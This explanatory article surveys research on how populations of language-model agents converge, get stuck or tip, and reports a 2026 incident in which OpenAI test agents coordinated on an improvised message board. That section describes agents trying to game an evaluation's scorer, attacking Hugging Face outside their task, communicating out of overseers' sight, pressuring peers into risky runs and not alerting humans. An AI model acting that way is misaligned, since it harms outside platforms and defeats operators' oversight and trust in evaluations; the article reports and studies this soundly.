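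Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why one agent may be enough. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see and M the messages that a team produces from C. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. Messages can leave out relevant information but can't add any that was not in C. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens for reasoning, a single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and the best kind of team 38.0. With only 100 tokens, the best team led by 37.0 to 29.0, though Tran and Kiela say this was too little for useful reasoning. Across the larger budgets, no kind of team was clearly better than a single agent.

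The theorem assumes that one agent has all the evidence and can use it well. Tran and Kiela point out that a team may catch up when the material is too long or noisy for one agent. The argument also doesn't apply to a group whose members gather different evidence, such as scouts that have visited different nest sites. But it does explain why comparisons need equal budgets. A team that uses four times as many tokens may do better because it has done more thinking.

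*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested seven ways of organising GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and likewise found gains on some tasks and losses on others. It compares whole designs, so it does not isolate the effect of adding agents.

Tasks whose parts depend on one another get harder to divide as a group grows. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the main code, and with two older models the share fell steeply. In groups of 80, agents using those models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked in shared files and still merged a high share of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing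 a chief executive made little difference, and every group produced a bad game.

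## Predicting which option a population settles on

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but their similarity also makes a group of them easier to forecast. If every agent responds to the others in the same way, a researcher can measure one agent's response and calculate what a large population will do. The method has four steps:

1. Show one agent many situations, such as 30, 50 or 70 per cent of its peers supporting option A, and record how often it chooses each option.
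2. Put these probabilities into a mean-field model, as biologists do with the rates at which scout bees recruit one another.
3. Find the model's stable states, which are the levels of support to which the group returns after a small disturbance.
4. Run real groups of agents and check whether they end up where the model predicts.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) applied the method to eight published simulations of language-model societies, spending only a few dollars on queries for the first step.

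### One agent's response to a majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "capitalism" versus "socialism" to "pizza" versus "pasta". Each group had 50 copies of one model. At every step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and chose an opinion. It had no memory and could not see its own previous choice, and nobody told it to agree with the others.

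Let m be option A's lead, the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone supports A and −1 when everyone supports B. For almost all the models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, or *majority force*, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The number h measures its own bias, which is positive if it prefers A.

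Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 69 per cent of the time. That falls to 31 per cent if 70 per cent of the others support B, and to 4 per cent if all of them do.

### When a group can get stuck on either option

If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(β(m + h)). The lead moves towards this value as agents choose again, and it stops changing when

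m = tanh(β(m + h)).

With β at 2 and h at 0.2, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable states, one at m = 0.98, where about 99 per cent of agents support A, and one at m = −0.87, where about 94 per cent support B. The third, m = −0.43, is the dividing line between them. A group of 50 that starts evenly split should settle on A, but one that starts with 36 or more supporters of B should settle on B, even though every agent prefers A. The state in which most agents support B is metastable. In a finite group, a run of unusual choices will eventually break it up, but the typical wait grows very quickly with group size.

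A stronger bias removes the trap. As h rises, the dividing line and the state in which B leads move closer together until they merge and disappear. At that point, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))), which equals β(1 − m²) at a solution. Setting this to 1 gives

m = −√(1 − 1/β),

with a minus sign because B is ahead. Rearranging the original equation gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting the value of m gives the critical bias:

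h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

A group can get stuck on the option it is biased against only if that bias is below a threshold that depends on β. The threshold is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27, for β = 2, and 0.408 − 0.434/1.2, or about 0.05, for β = 1.2. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steep enough to create a second stable state.

| Majority force β | Critical bias | How often an agent with that bias chooses its preferred option at an even split |
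|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

The last column shows that a group may stay with one option even when its agents individually have a clear preference for the other. With β at 5, the group could stay with B once B was established, even if agents would choose A 99 times out of 100 when their peers are evenly split.

### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

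In groups of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, the starting split affected the final choice on one topic but not on another. Groups choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first when they started evenly split. When 70 to 80 per cent of the agents started with the second, runs could end on either option, and when 90 per cent did, nearly all runs stayed with the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on either side of the gender question, so the result depends on the model as well as the topic.

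To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 opinion pairs at random for each model and ran ten groups on each pair. Each group started with 95 per cent of its agents supporting the opinion the model favoured less. The calculated boundary separated the pairs on which groups kept that opinion from those on which they switched.

For Gemma 3 27B, over 60 per cent of the 100 pairs fell in the region with two stable states, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. These percentages depend on the list of opinions, most of which concern political disputes. De Marzo and colleagues also measured them with the models' reasoning turned off or down.

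The curve stayed S-shaped across five versions of the prompt, three levels of randomness in the model's output, and groups of 20 to 500, but its parameters changed. In larger groups, β stayed the same or rose and the bias tended to shrink, which makes getting stuck more likely. Rewording the prompt's introduction was enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split, whether or not this outcome conflicts with what people want.

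### Tipping a group and bringing it back

Stubborn agents can push a group from one stable state to the other. Suppose there are z stubborn supporters of B for every ordinary agent. If A's lead among the ordinary agents is m, the lead they see in the whole group is (m − z)/(1 + z), so the equation becomes

m = tanh(β((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)).

In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the state in which A leads disappears when z reaches about 0.40, so it would take about 20 stubborn agents to tip 50 ordinary ones away from the option they prefer. If the stubborn agents then left, the group would stay with B. Bringing it back to A would take only two or three stubborn supporters of A, because the ordinary agents' own bias favours A.

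The group's state therefore depends on its history, an effect called *hysteresis*. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated it by starting with 30 stubborn supporters of one opinion, gradually replacing them with 30 supporters of the other, and then reversing the process. The groups switched opinion at a different point in each direction. Between those points, two groups with the same members could hold opposite opinions. The switching points were mostly close to the calculated ones, although individual results varied.

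According to the paper's abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can tip a population permanently. But the number was not small in the run the paper illustrates, where 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and made up 41 per cent of the group. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, and the 50 ordinary agents returned to their original opinion after the others left.

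The paper also says that, for opinion pairs deep inside the region with two stable states, fewer than 10 per cent stubborn agents can be enough to tip a group, but its own equation suggests the opposite. So few can tip a group away from its preferred option only if β is below about 1.5 and the agents have almost no preference, which puts the pair near the edge of the region. A stronger majority force (a higher β) makes an existing majority harder to overturn. With no bias, the threshold is about 10 stubborn agents for 50 ordinary ones when β is 2, and 24 when β is 5. Chance can tip a small group somewhat below this threshold. Stubborn agents also gain influence if they post more often than the rest, since ordinary agents respond to the opinions they see.

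### Agents that meet in pairs

Many agents learn what others have chosen only from the agents they deal with. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with the *naming game*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a larger group.

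An agent's response now depends on its memory, so one curve cannot describe it. Each remembered round has four possible combinations of words, which makes 1,365 possible memories of up to five rounds. For each memory, Flint and colleagues tabulated the probability that the language model gave to each word. They then simulated agents that drew their words from this table. As a check, they ran one model 1,000 times on each of 64 shorter memories. The results differed significantly from the table in four cases, about as many as chance would produce.

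The corresponding mean-field model tracks the share of agents with each memory. If x_k is the share with memory k, then

rate of change of x_k = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum counts the agents that arrive at memory k, and the first term removes those that had it before. In most cases, the only steady states are those in which every agent remembers nothing but one word.

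Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 pairs of words that earlier research had linked to social bias. In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on it more often than their initial preference would suggest.
- It created them. Agents that at first chose evenly between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often.
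- It reversed them. Agents that at first preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay" more often.

These examples come from groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Models whose agents started out alike could also settle on different options as groups. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Testing an agent before it interacted with others would not have revealed this difference.

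Larger groups were more predictable. As groups of GPT-4o grew, the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent. In a small group, a few early matches can by chance fill most agents' memories with the same word, but as groups grow this luck averages out and the agents' shared tendency determines the outcome. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A small test can therefore give the wrong forecast for a large group. For example, with Llama, the switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

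Large groups of Llama, however, often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or "less" and "more". The mean-field model correctly predicted this, because for these pairs it had no fully stable state in which everyone used the same word.

Even if a population starting fresh is certain to settle on one word, that outcome may be reversible. With GPT-4o, the mean-field model has a stable state for "White" as well as for "African", so a group that already used "White" could keep it. With Llama, universal use of "White" is unstable, so a few agents using the other word could start a change. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later calculated what share of agents would have to be stubborn to change an established word. For one pair of words in groups of a DeepSeek model, the share was 3 per cent in one direction and more than 63 per cent in the other. The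 thresholds also changed with the other words available, so a forecaster could not measure a population's resistance once and reuse the result.

In an August 2026 article for City St George's, University of London, Quadir reports that the simulations included up to a million agents. The simulations measured only the gap between individual and collective choices, not whether either matched what people wanted.

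### Why a larger group may fail to agree

In the naming game, larger groups usually agreed more reliably on the same word, but size can have the opposite effect when agents have to read a list of everyone's choices. ScienceAlert describes an experiment, published by De Marzo and two colleagues in 2026, in which agents chose between two meaningless options. Agreement became extremely unlikely in groups of more than about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. The limit for GPT-4 Turbo was around 1,000 or higher, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

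The equation for a stuck group also explains this limit. When agents have no bias, the equation becomes m = tanh(βm), and a majority can sustain itself only if β is above 1. With some models, β falls as the list gets longer. Itkin found that these models could identify a large majority in a list of any length but had trouble detecting a small one. When he gave GPT-4o the totals as well as the list, its β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. The limit came from poor counting, so a developer could change the group's behaviour just by adding a tally to the prompt.

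The exact limits are less certain than the explanation. Itkin estimated a limit of about 900 agents for GPT-4o, more than ten times the published figure, and he does not claim that his absolute values are accurate.

### Parallel worlds with different hits

Even complete knowledge of individual preferences may not be enough to predict the winner. The classic demonstration is Music Lab, an online experiment in which visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran it twice, with 14,341 participants in all (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Each time, about 1,400 people chose without seeing what others had done. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded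 each song.

All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds differed more in the second run, in which the website listed songs in order of downloads. Adding people would probably not have made the hits more predictable, since the measure of unpredictability was fairly stable as each world grew.

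The Music Lab result looks inconsistent with the naming game, in which larger groups were more predictable. One likely reason is that agents in the naming game remember only the last five rounds, while a download count never shrinks, so an early lead in Music Lab stayed visible to everyone who came later. Similarly, a pheromone trail that evaporates slowly keeps ants on the branch they happened to use first.

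An option can become popular because people believe it already is. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity rankings. Most songs then gained or lost listeners in line with their false ranking, although the best ones eventually recovered.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents and 13 language models. The agents saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model was run in one world in which agents chose independently and 16 in which they saw earlier recommendations. Eight of those 16 worlds listed the songs in order of popularity.

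Two random halves of an independent world had almost identical tastes, so the agents' separate preferences were easy to measure. Those preferences were a poor guide to what agents recommended once they could see the counts. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones better than the independent world did in all 13 models when the list was ordered by popularity, and in 12 when it was not. Each of these worlds had 720 agents, so the first 4 per cent largely shaped what the rest recommended.

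On average, choices in the agents' shared worlds differed from independent taste about nine times as much as in the human ones when songs were in random order, and four times as much when they were ordered by popularity. This comparison is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and had to pick exactly four songs. The differences between models are better evidence. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected, and when songs were ordered by popularity, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

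More capable models were also less easily swayed, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow majorities more closely. The difference in tasks may explain this. Agents can form a judgement about lyrics, but when they choose between two bare labels they have little besides the majority and their own bias to guide them. Forecasters should therefore measure an agent's response on the actual task.

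### Mixed groups and questions with right answers

A group that combines several models needs an average of their response curves, and the result can be surprising. Suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.3 towards A, the other half have the same bias towards B, and β is 2 for all of them. This bias is above the critical value of 0.27, so a group of either kind alone has only one stable state. For the mixed group, the equation is

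m = ½ tanh(2(m + 0.3)) + ½ tanh(2(m − 0.3)).

The mixed population has two stable solutions, in which about 96 per cent of the agents support A or about 96 per cent support B. Mixing two predictable populations can therefore produce one whose outcome depends on chance or on how it starts.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) makes forecasts for more varied groups. The study covered over 10,000 groups, mostly with 32 agents that had different personas or expertise. The agents exchanged short arguments for eight rounds, and each knew which of its contacts were friendly or unfriendly. Some groups discussed political statements, and others chose between two answers to a mathematics problem. El and colleagues fitted a rule in which an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and its contacts' opinions, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts.

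On new questions, this fitted rule predicted an agent's next opinion with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. A mean-field model that ignored the network scored 54 to 74 per cent. Forecasting a whole discussion from the opening opinions was harder, and the rule scored 61 to 77 per cent. On this task, its advantage nearly disappeared for one AI model discussing new mathematics problems, where the rule scored 68.4 per cent and the mean-field model 68.3.

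The fitted rule also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It predicted the next opinion with about 80 per cent accuracy and the course of a whole discussion with about 70 per cent.

Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because when El and colleagues reran a group with the same agents, network and question, the result was often different. They therefore also predicted how often groups would agree, split or change sides. These forecasts were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

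On mathematics problems, groups moved from an incorrect majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. In the fitted rule, agents with the correct answer had more influence on their contacts, perhaps because they could give better reasons. The number of agents supporting each answer is therefore not enough to predict which one a group will settle on if its members exchange arguments. On political statements, which had no correct answer, majorities moved from left-wing to right-wing positions more often than the reverse.

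### What the agents see and remember

Itkin argues that the accuracy of a mean-field forecast depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all agents respond to one shared signal, such as a site-wide list of popular posts, the error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times as large should have a tenth of the error. If separate communities see different signals, some error remains however many agents are added, and the forecaster has to model each community. If agents see only their neighbours, the forecaster also has to account for the network connecting them.

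Itkin tested the first two cases on response curves from 13 model-prompt combinations, using models from five companies. Twelve behaved as predicted. The exception, GPT-4o mini, moved in the right direction but missed the target he had set in advance.

Memory also complicates prediction, because two agents that see the same thing may respond differently if their past experiences differ. In tests with a DeepSeek model, earlier interactions carried 47 per cent as much weight as the current one. Nearly all of that weight came from the last few interactions, so a forecast may need only a short history. However, an agent that keeps permanent notes could behave very differently.

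Itkin also warns against treating every match as a success. One published economic simulation reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. Households that decided at random whether to work reproduced it even better, with a correlation of −0.998, because the simulation calculated output almost directly from employment. A forecast of a group's behaviour has to do better than a model in which agents ignore one another or choose at random.

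### Options that the agents invent

All these equations need a list of options, so they can't cover one that the agents have yet to invent.

The distribution of popularity may still be predictable. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a small public wiki, which asked each for a username. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the names of 1,201 of these agents. Most names combined a few short pieces, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". In their model, a newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93 per cent chance of copying from one of the last 30 names, and otherwise it invents a new piece.

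This simple model produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki. Its most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432. The model's rate of invention was fitted to the same data, so this was not a forecast. The model also could not predict which pieces would catch on. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, apparently only because some agent had used them first.

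### What to measure before making a forecast

The table shows what the evidence suggests a forecaster can predict and what has to be known first.

| Forecast | What to measure first |
|---|---|
| Whether an established option can last | Agents' responses to majorities of different sizes, on the actual task |
| How many stubborn agents would tip the group | The same responses, the current majority and how visible each agent is |
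| How often each option wins | The starting choices, the size of the group, and what agents see and remember |
| How unequal popularity will be | How often agents copy, from whom, and how often they invent something |

The hardest outcome to predict is which of several similar options will win when agents can still see early choices. A forecaster can make a better prediction by waiting for the first few dozen choices, which may reveal more than any test of individual agents. None of these measurements shows whether the winning option is good.

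The measurements also have to be precise. Suppose β is known to be 2 and a forecaster estimates the bias by showing an agent an even split. The group can get stuck if the agent chooses its preferred option less than 74 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 69 per cent, 100 queries give a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, which is too large to tell which side of the boundary the group is on. 1,000 queries reduce the error to about 1.5 points, which is small enough. Spreading the same number of queries across many different splits would work better. The forecaster must also use the prompt that the agents will receive, because a change of wording can matter so much.

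A few complete runs are a useful check on the calculation but may miss rare outcomes. If a group settles on the wrong option in one run out of 20, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of 20 test runs will show this failure. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

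## Recruitment among OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, language-model agents at OpenAI formed a large group that nobody had planned, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in most of the experiments above, they had no list of options to choose from. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. Two work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a collective search that no experimenter had set up.

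### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had enough computation to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

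Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in a software store that the other agents also used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three, and many later arrivals came from new sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Its growth therefore reflects OpenAI's launch schedule as well as recruitment, and does not fit a simple epidemic model.

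OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how similar channels began during training. An agent would write a note as a memory aid or to test the system, and another would find it, infer that other agents were present and start using the same place to communicate. This is close to the stigmergy that Grassé saw in termites. On the ants' bridge, the branch that opened first kept the traffic, but being first gave a board no such lasting advantage. Agents in the July test had started another board about five hours before the main one, and it attracted far less use.

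Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. AI agents did most of the reading and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the incident as crowd behaviour under pressure, notes that the investigators themselves saw this as a risk. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of motives. Of 100 messages chosen at random, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that sent them.

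### How the attack gained members

For the first two days, the agents on the board worked mainly on ways to get a passing score on impossible tasks. On 10 July some of them turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about how the scoring worked. Early on 11 July one agent got a promising result. Another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then left other projects to join.

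Wijk and colleagues measured recruitment among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. In the sample-and-adopt model with β at 0.7, that rise would take more than four rounds in which only the winning option gave a good signal. A post on the board could recruit faster than a scout bee's dance, which reaches only nearby bees, because every agent could read it.

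Factors other than the reproduced result also influenced recruitment. Recruitment peaked about four hours after the first success and surged again around noon, and further results arrived that afternoon. Some agents may have taken part only briefly. No comparison group saw the first claim without the reproduction, so the timing isn't enough to determine how much the reproduction mattered.

The investigators had an AI program label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 25 as having an assignment or following a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several labels, and nobody checked them in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack looked useful for their own tasks, and did not need an order to do so.

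### Checks, specialists and volunteers

Another technique spread after an agent posted a working version with instructions. Several other agents reproduced it, and nearly a hundred eventually used it or a successor. At least three agents seem to have found something similar earlier, but their versions did not spread. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because those agents had not posted an easy-to-use package, though errors in the reconstructed times could also explain the apparent order. Seeley and Buhrman's swarm missed the best box for a similar reason, as two scouts found it but neither danced to advertise it.

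Conventions also spread by copying. The first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board received no messages in it. A second agent reinvented the idea about five hours later. Roughly eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and a different agent explicitly copied it. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes held over 19,000 messages.

Agents also specialised. Those with the same task formed teams, and those in the attack took on separate "lanes" of work. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. One agent agreed to a test that might crash its workspace and said it would report back, but it sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents had warned against repeating the test.

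The agents often volunteered for risky experiments, although self-interest should have led them to explore too little. Many of the volunteers had little computation left or believed that their own tasks were already lost, and other agents used this to pressure them. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt shortly before submitting it, because it judged the danger to its task too great. A model of this group would therefore need an exploration rate that rises as an agent's prospects fall, unlike μ in the sample-and-adopt model, which is the same for every agent.

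### Coordinators, vetoes and an agent that declined

In early August, before the investigators' report appeared, baronca argued that the agents had not needed a commander. No agent directed the whole group, but a few had far more influence than the rest. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about a fifth on 9 July to about a twentieth by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. These shares are uncertain because they combine two ways of classifying messages. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

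Mean-field models treat agents in the same state as interchangeable, so they can't represent one agent that assigns work to hundreds. A forecaster who had measured how a typical agent responds to a majority would still not have known which agents would become coordinators or what work they would assign.

The agents also had a rough equivalent of stop signals. They posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another from acting, and a single objection could be enough. When one agent asked on the board whether it should email an outside researcher for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. But the group had no quorum or fixed time for objections. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

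At least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided changes that could disrupt Hugging Face's running systems but otherwise continued the attack. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. An agent that quietly stays away withdraws only its own support, whereas a bee that gives stop signals also reduces other bees' support.

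### Working around a check that did not exist

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had a method that produced the correct answer to any task. One agent confirmed that it worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted these answers and received perfect scores. Instead, they spent days looking for ways around a second check that did not exist. They thought it would reject any answer obtained in an unintended way.

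The mistaken belief was reasonable at first, because the instructions warned agents that other approaches would fail, and a paper they had read about the test seemed to describe the check. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not easily report its score to the others. Agents then passed the belief to one another, including through the notes that the board's founder gave its successor.

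More agreement could not correct this error, because the agents were relying on the same evidence. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, 1,200 agents with perfectly correlated errors are equivalent to one independent agent. Some agents even warned newcomers not to look at the ready-made answers, which were the best option, because they thought that seeing one would ruin their chances with the scorer. This is like scouts in a bee swarm giving stop signals to bees dancing for the best site.

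Three separate questions apply to any collective search: whether the agents agree, whether their choice is good by their own measure, and whether it is what the operator wanted. In this incident, the agents largely agreed on the attack, but it was a poor choice by their own measure because they already had answers that would have passed. It was also not what OpenAI wanted, which was to find out whether the models could solve the tasks as set.

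### Why so many agents behaved alike

Convergence on the board does not prove that the agents influenced one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models the incident as an epidemic, in which a deviation appears, spreads from agent to agent and may die out, but it acknowledges that the convergence alone cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

The board may instead have attracted agents that were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that models had solved. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part, perhaps because they had more time to find the board.

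Selection is therefore a good explanation of who used the board, but it does not explain why agents already there changed projects on 11 July. The transcripts also cover only agents that interacted with the board, so they can't show what similar agents did without it.

Shared training could explain why many agents had the same idea independently. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and some of that training happened while agents were using an earlier improvised board. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases became much more common. It also fits this explanation that the agent that founded the main July board did not know about a board started five hours earlier. However, OpenAI's training cannot be the only cause. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards among other companies'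 agents, and *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes a code repository at the UK AI Security Institute that became such a board.

A common incentive may be enough for agents to start coordinating on a message board. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gave half of its agents tasks they could not finish. One line in a configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had assigned to the agents. They began to coordinate on it, which reproduced the first step of the incident but not the later rush from one project to another.

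That rush is the best evidence for contagion, because the agents involved had already found the board and their training had not changed. OpenAI also names messages from other agents as one cause, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. An agent might have joined because it had read a convincing result, or because many others had joined. The labelled motives suggest the first explanation, although one agent's reference to its peers supports the second.

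De Marzo and colleagues applied a copying model to usernames on a public wiki. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* reports that a model of this kind also applies to which page an agent wrote on and how it worded its report, and that it reproduces the crowding onto a few pages. A page's popularity is therefore hard to interpret, because agents can crowd onto it without judging it better than the rest. An experimenter could separate the effect of popularity from the effect of the result itself by showing agents the same result while varying how many others appeared to have joined.

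### How a board returned and the attack faded

OpenAI's agents had built an earlier message board before the main July one. They had been leaving one another messages in the software store since May, and on 4 July their heavy use of the store caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI cleared the earlier board by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were using a new board the next day.

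baronca described this as a group rebuilding its channel. The new board's founder, however, belonged to a newly launched set of agents, and the old messages were gone. It worked out for itself how to leave messages in the store. The later agents therefore seem to have reinvented the board, helped by similar tasks and training, so clearing the old messages was unlikely to prevent another.

The attack slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

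This does not clearly show how much the coordinators mattered, because the group lost many other members at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. The remaining agents went back to an earlier project, and a new coordinator became active on 13 July. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages so that others could verify who had sent them. Another set of agents found the board after the period the investigators studied, and also adopted the signatures.

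## Agents that misreport quality or never change their choice

The OpenAI agents that warned one another about a second check made an honest mistake. A group may also contain members that are broken or that work against it, and the harm they do depends on which part of the process they disrupt.

### Three kinds of faulty agent

Besides stubborn agents, there are false advertisers, which report that a bad option is good, and erratic agents, which choose or report at random, perhaps because a sensor has failed. Engineers often call false advertisers and erratic agents *Byzantine*, a term for agents that do not behave as intended, whether through malice or malfunction.

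The sample-and-adopt rule, in which agents copy a choice and then test it, shows what each kind of agent disrupts. In the earlier example, the better option tests well 80 per cent of the time, the worse one 50 per cent, and β is 0.7. If each agent runs its own test, luck averages out in a large group, and agents adopt the better option 62 per cent of the times they sample it and the worse one 50 per cent.

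An agent that misreports quality corrupts the adopt step only if other agents believe it. An agent that believes the worse option has just tested well adopts it 70 per cent of the time, which is more often than it adopts the better one. If the agent runs its own test instead, the figure falls back to 50 per cent, and the false report's only effect is to prompt that test.

An erratic agent also corrupts the adopt step, but it favours neither option. If a quarter of the agents ignore the tests and adopt half of what they sample, the better option spreads about a quarter more slowly but still wins.

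A stubborn agent corrupts the sample step. It makes no claim that a test could refute, and it appears in every round as a supporter of its option, while ordinary agents sit out whenever they reject what they sampled. Let there be z stubborn supporters of the worse option for every ordinary agent, let p be the better option's share of the choices that agents can copy, and ignore exploration. Each round then produces, per ordinary agent, 0.62p choices of the better option and 0.5(1 − p) + z choices of the worse one. The better option keeps its share only if these add up to 0.62, which gives

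worse option's share = z / (0.62 − 0.5) = z / 0.12.

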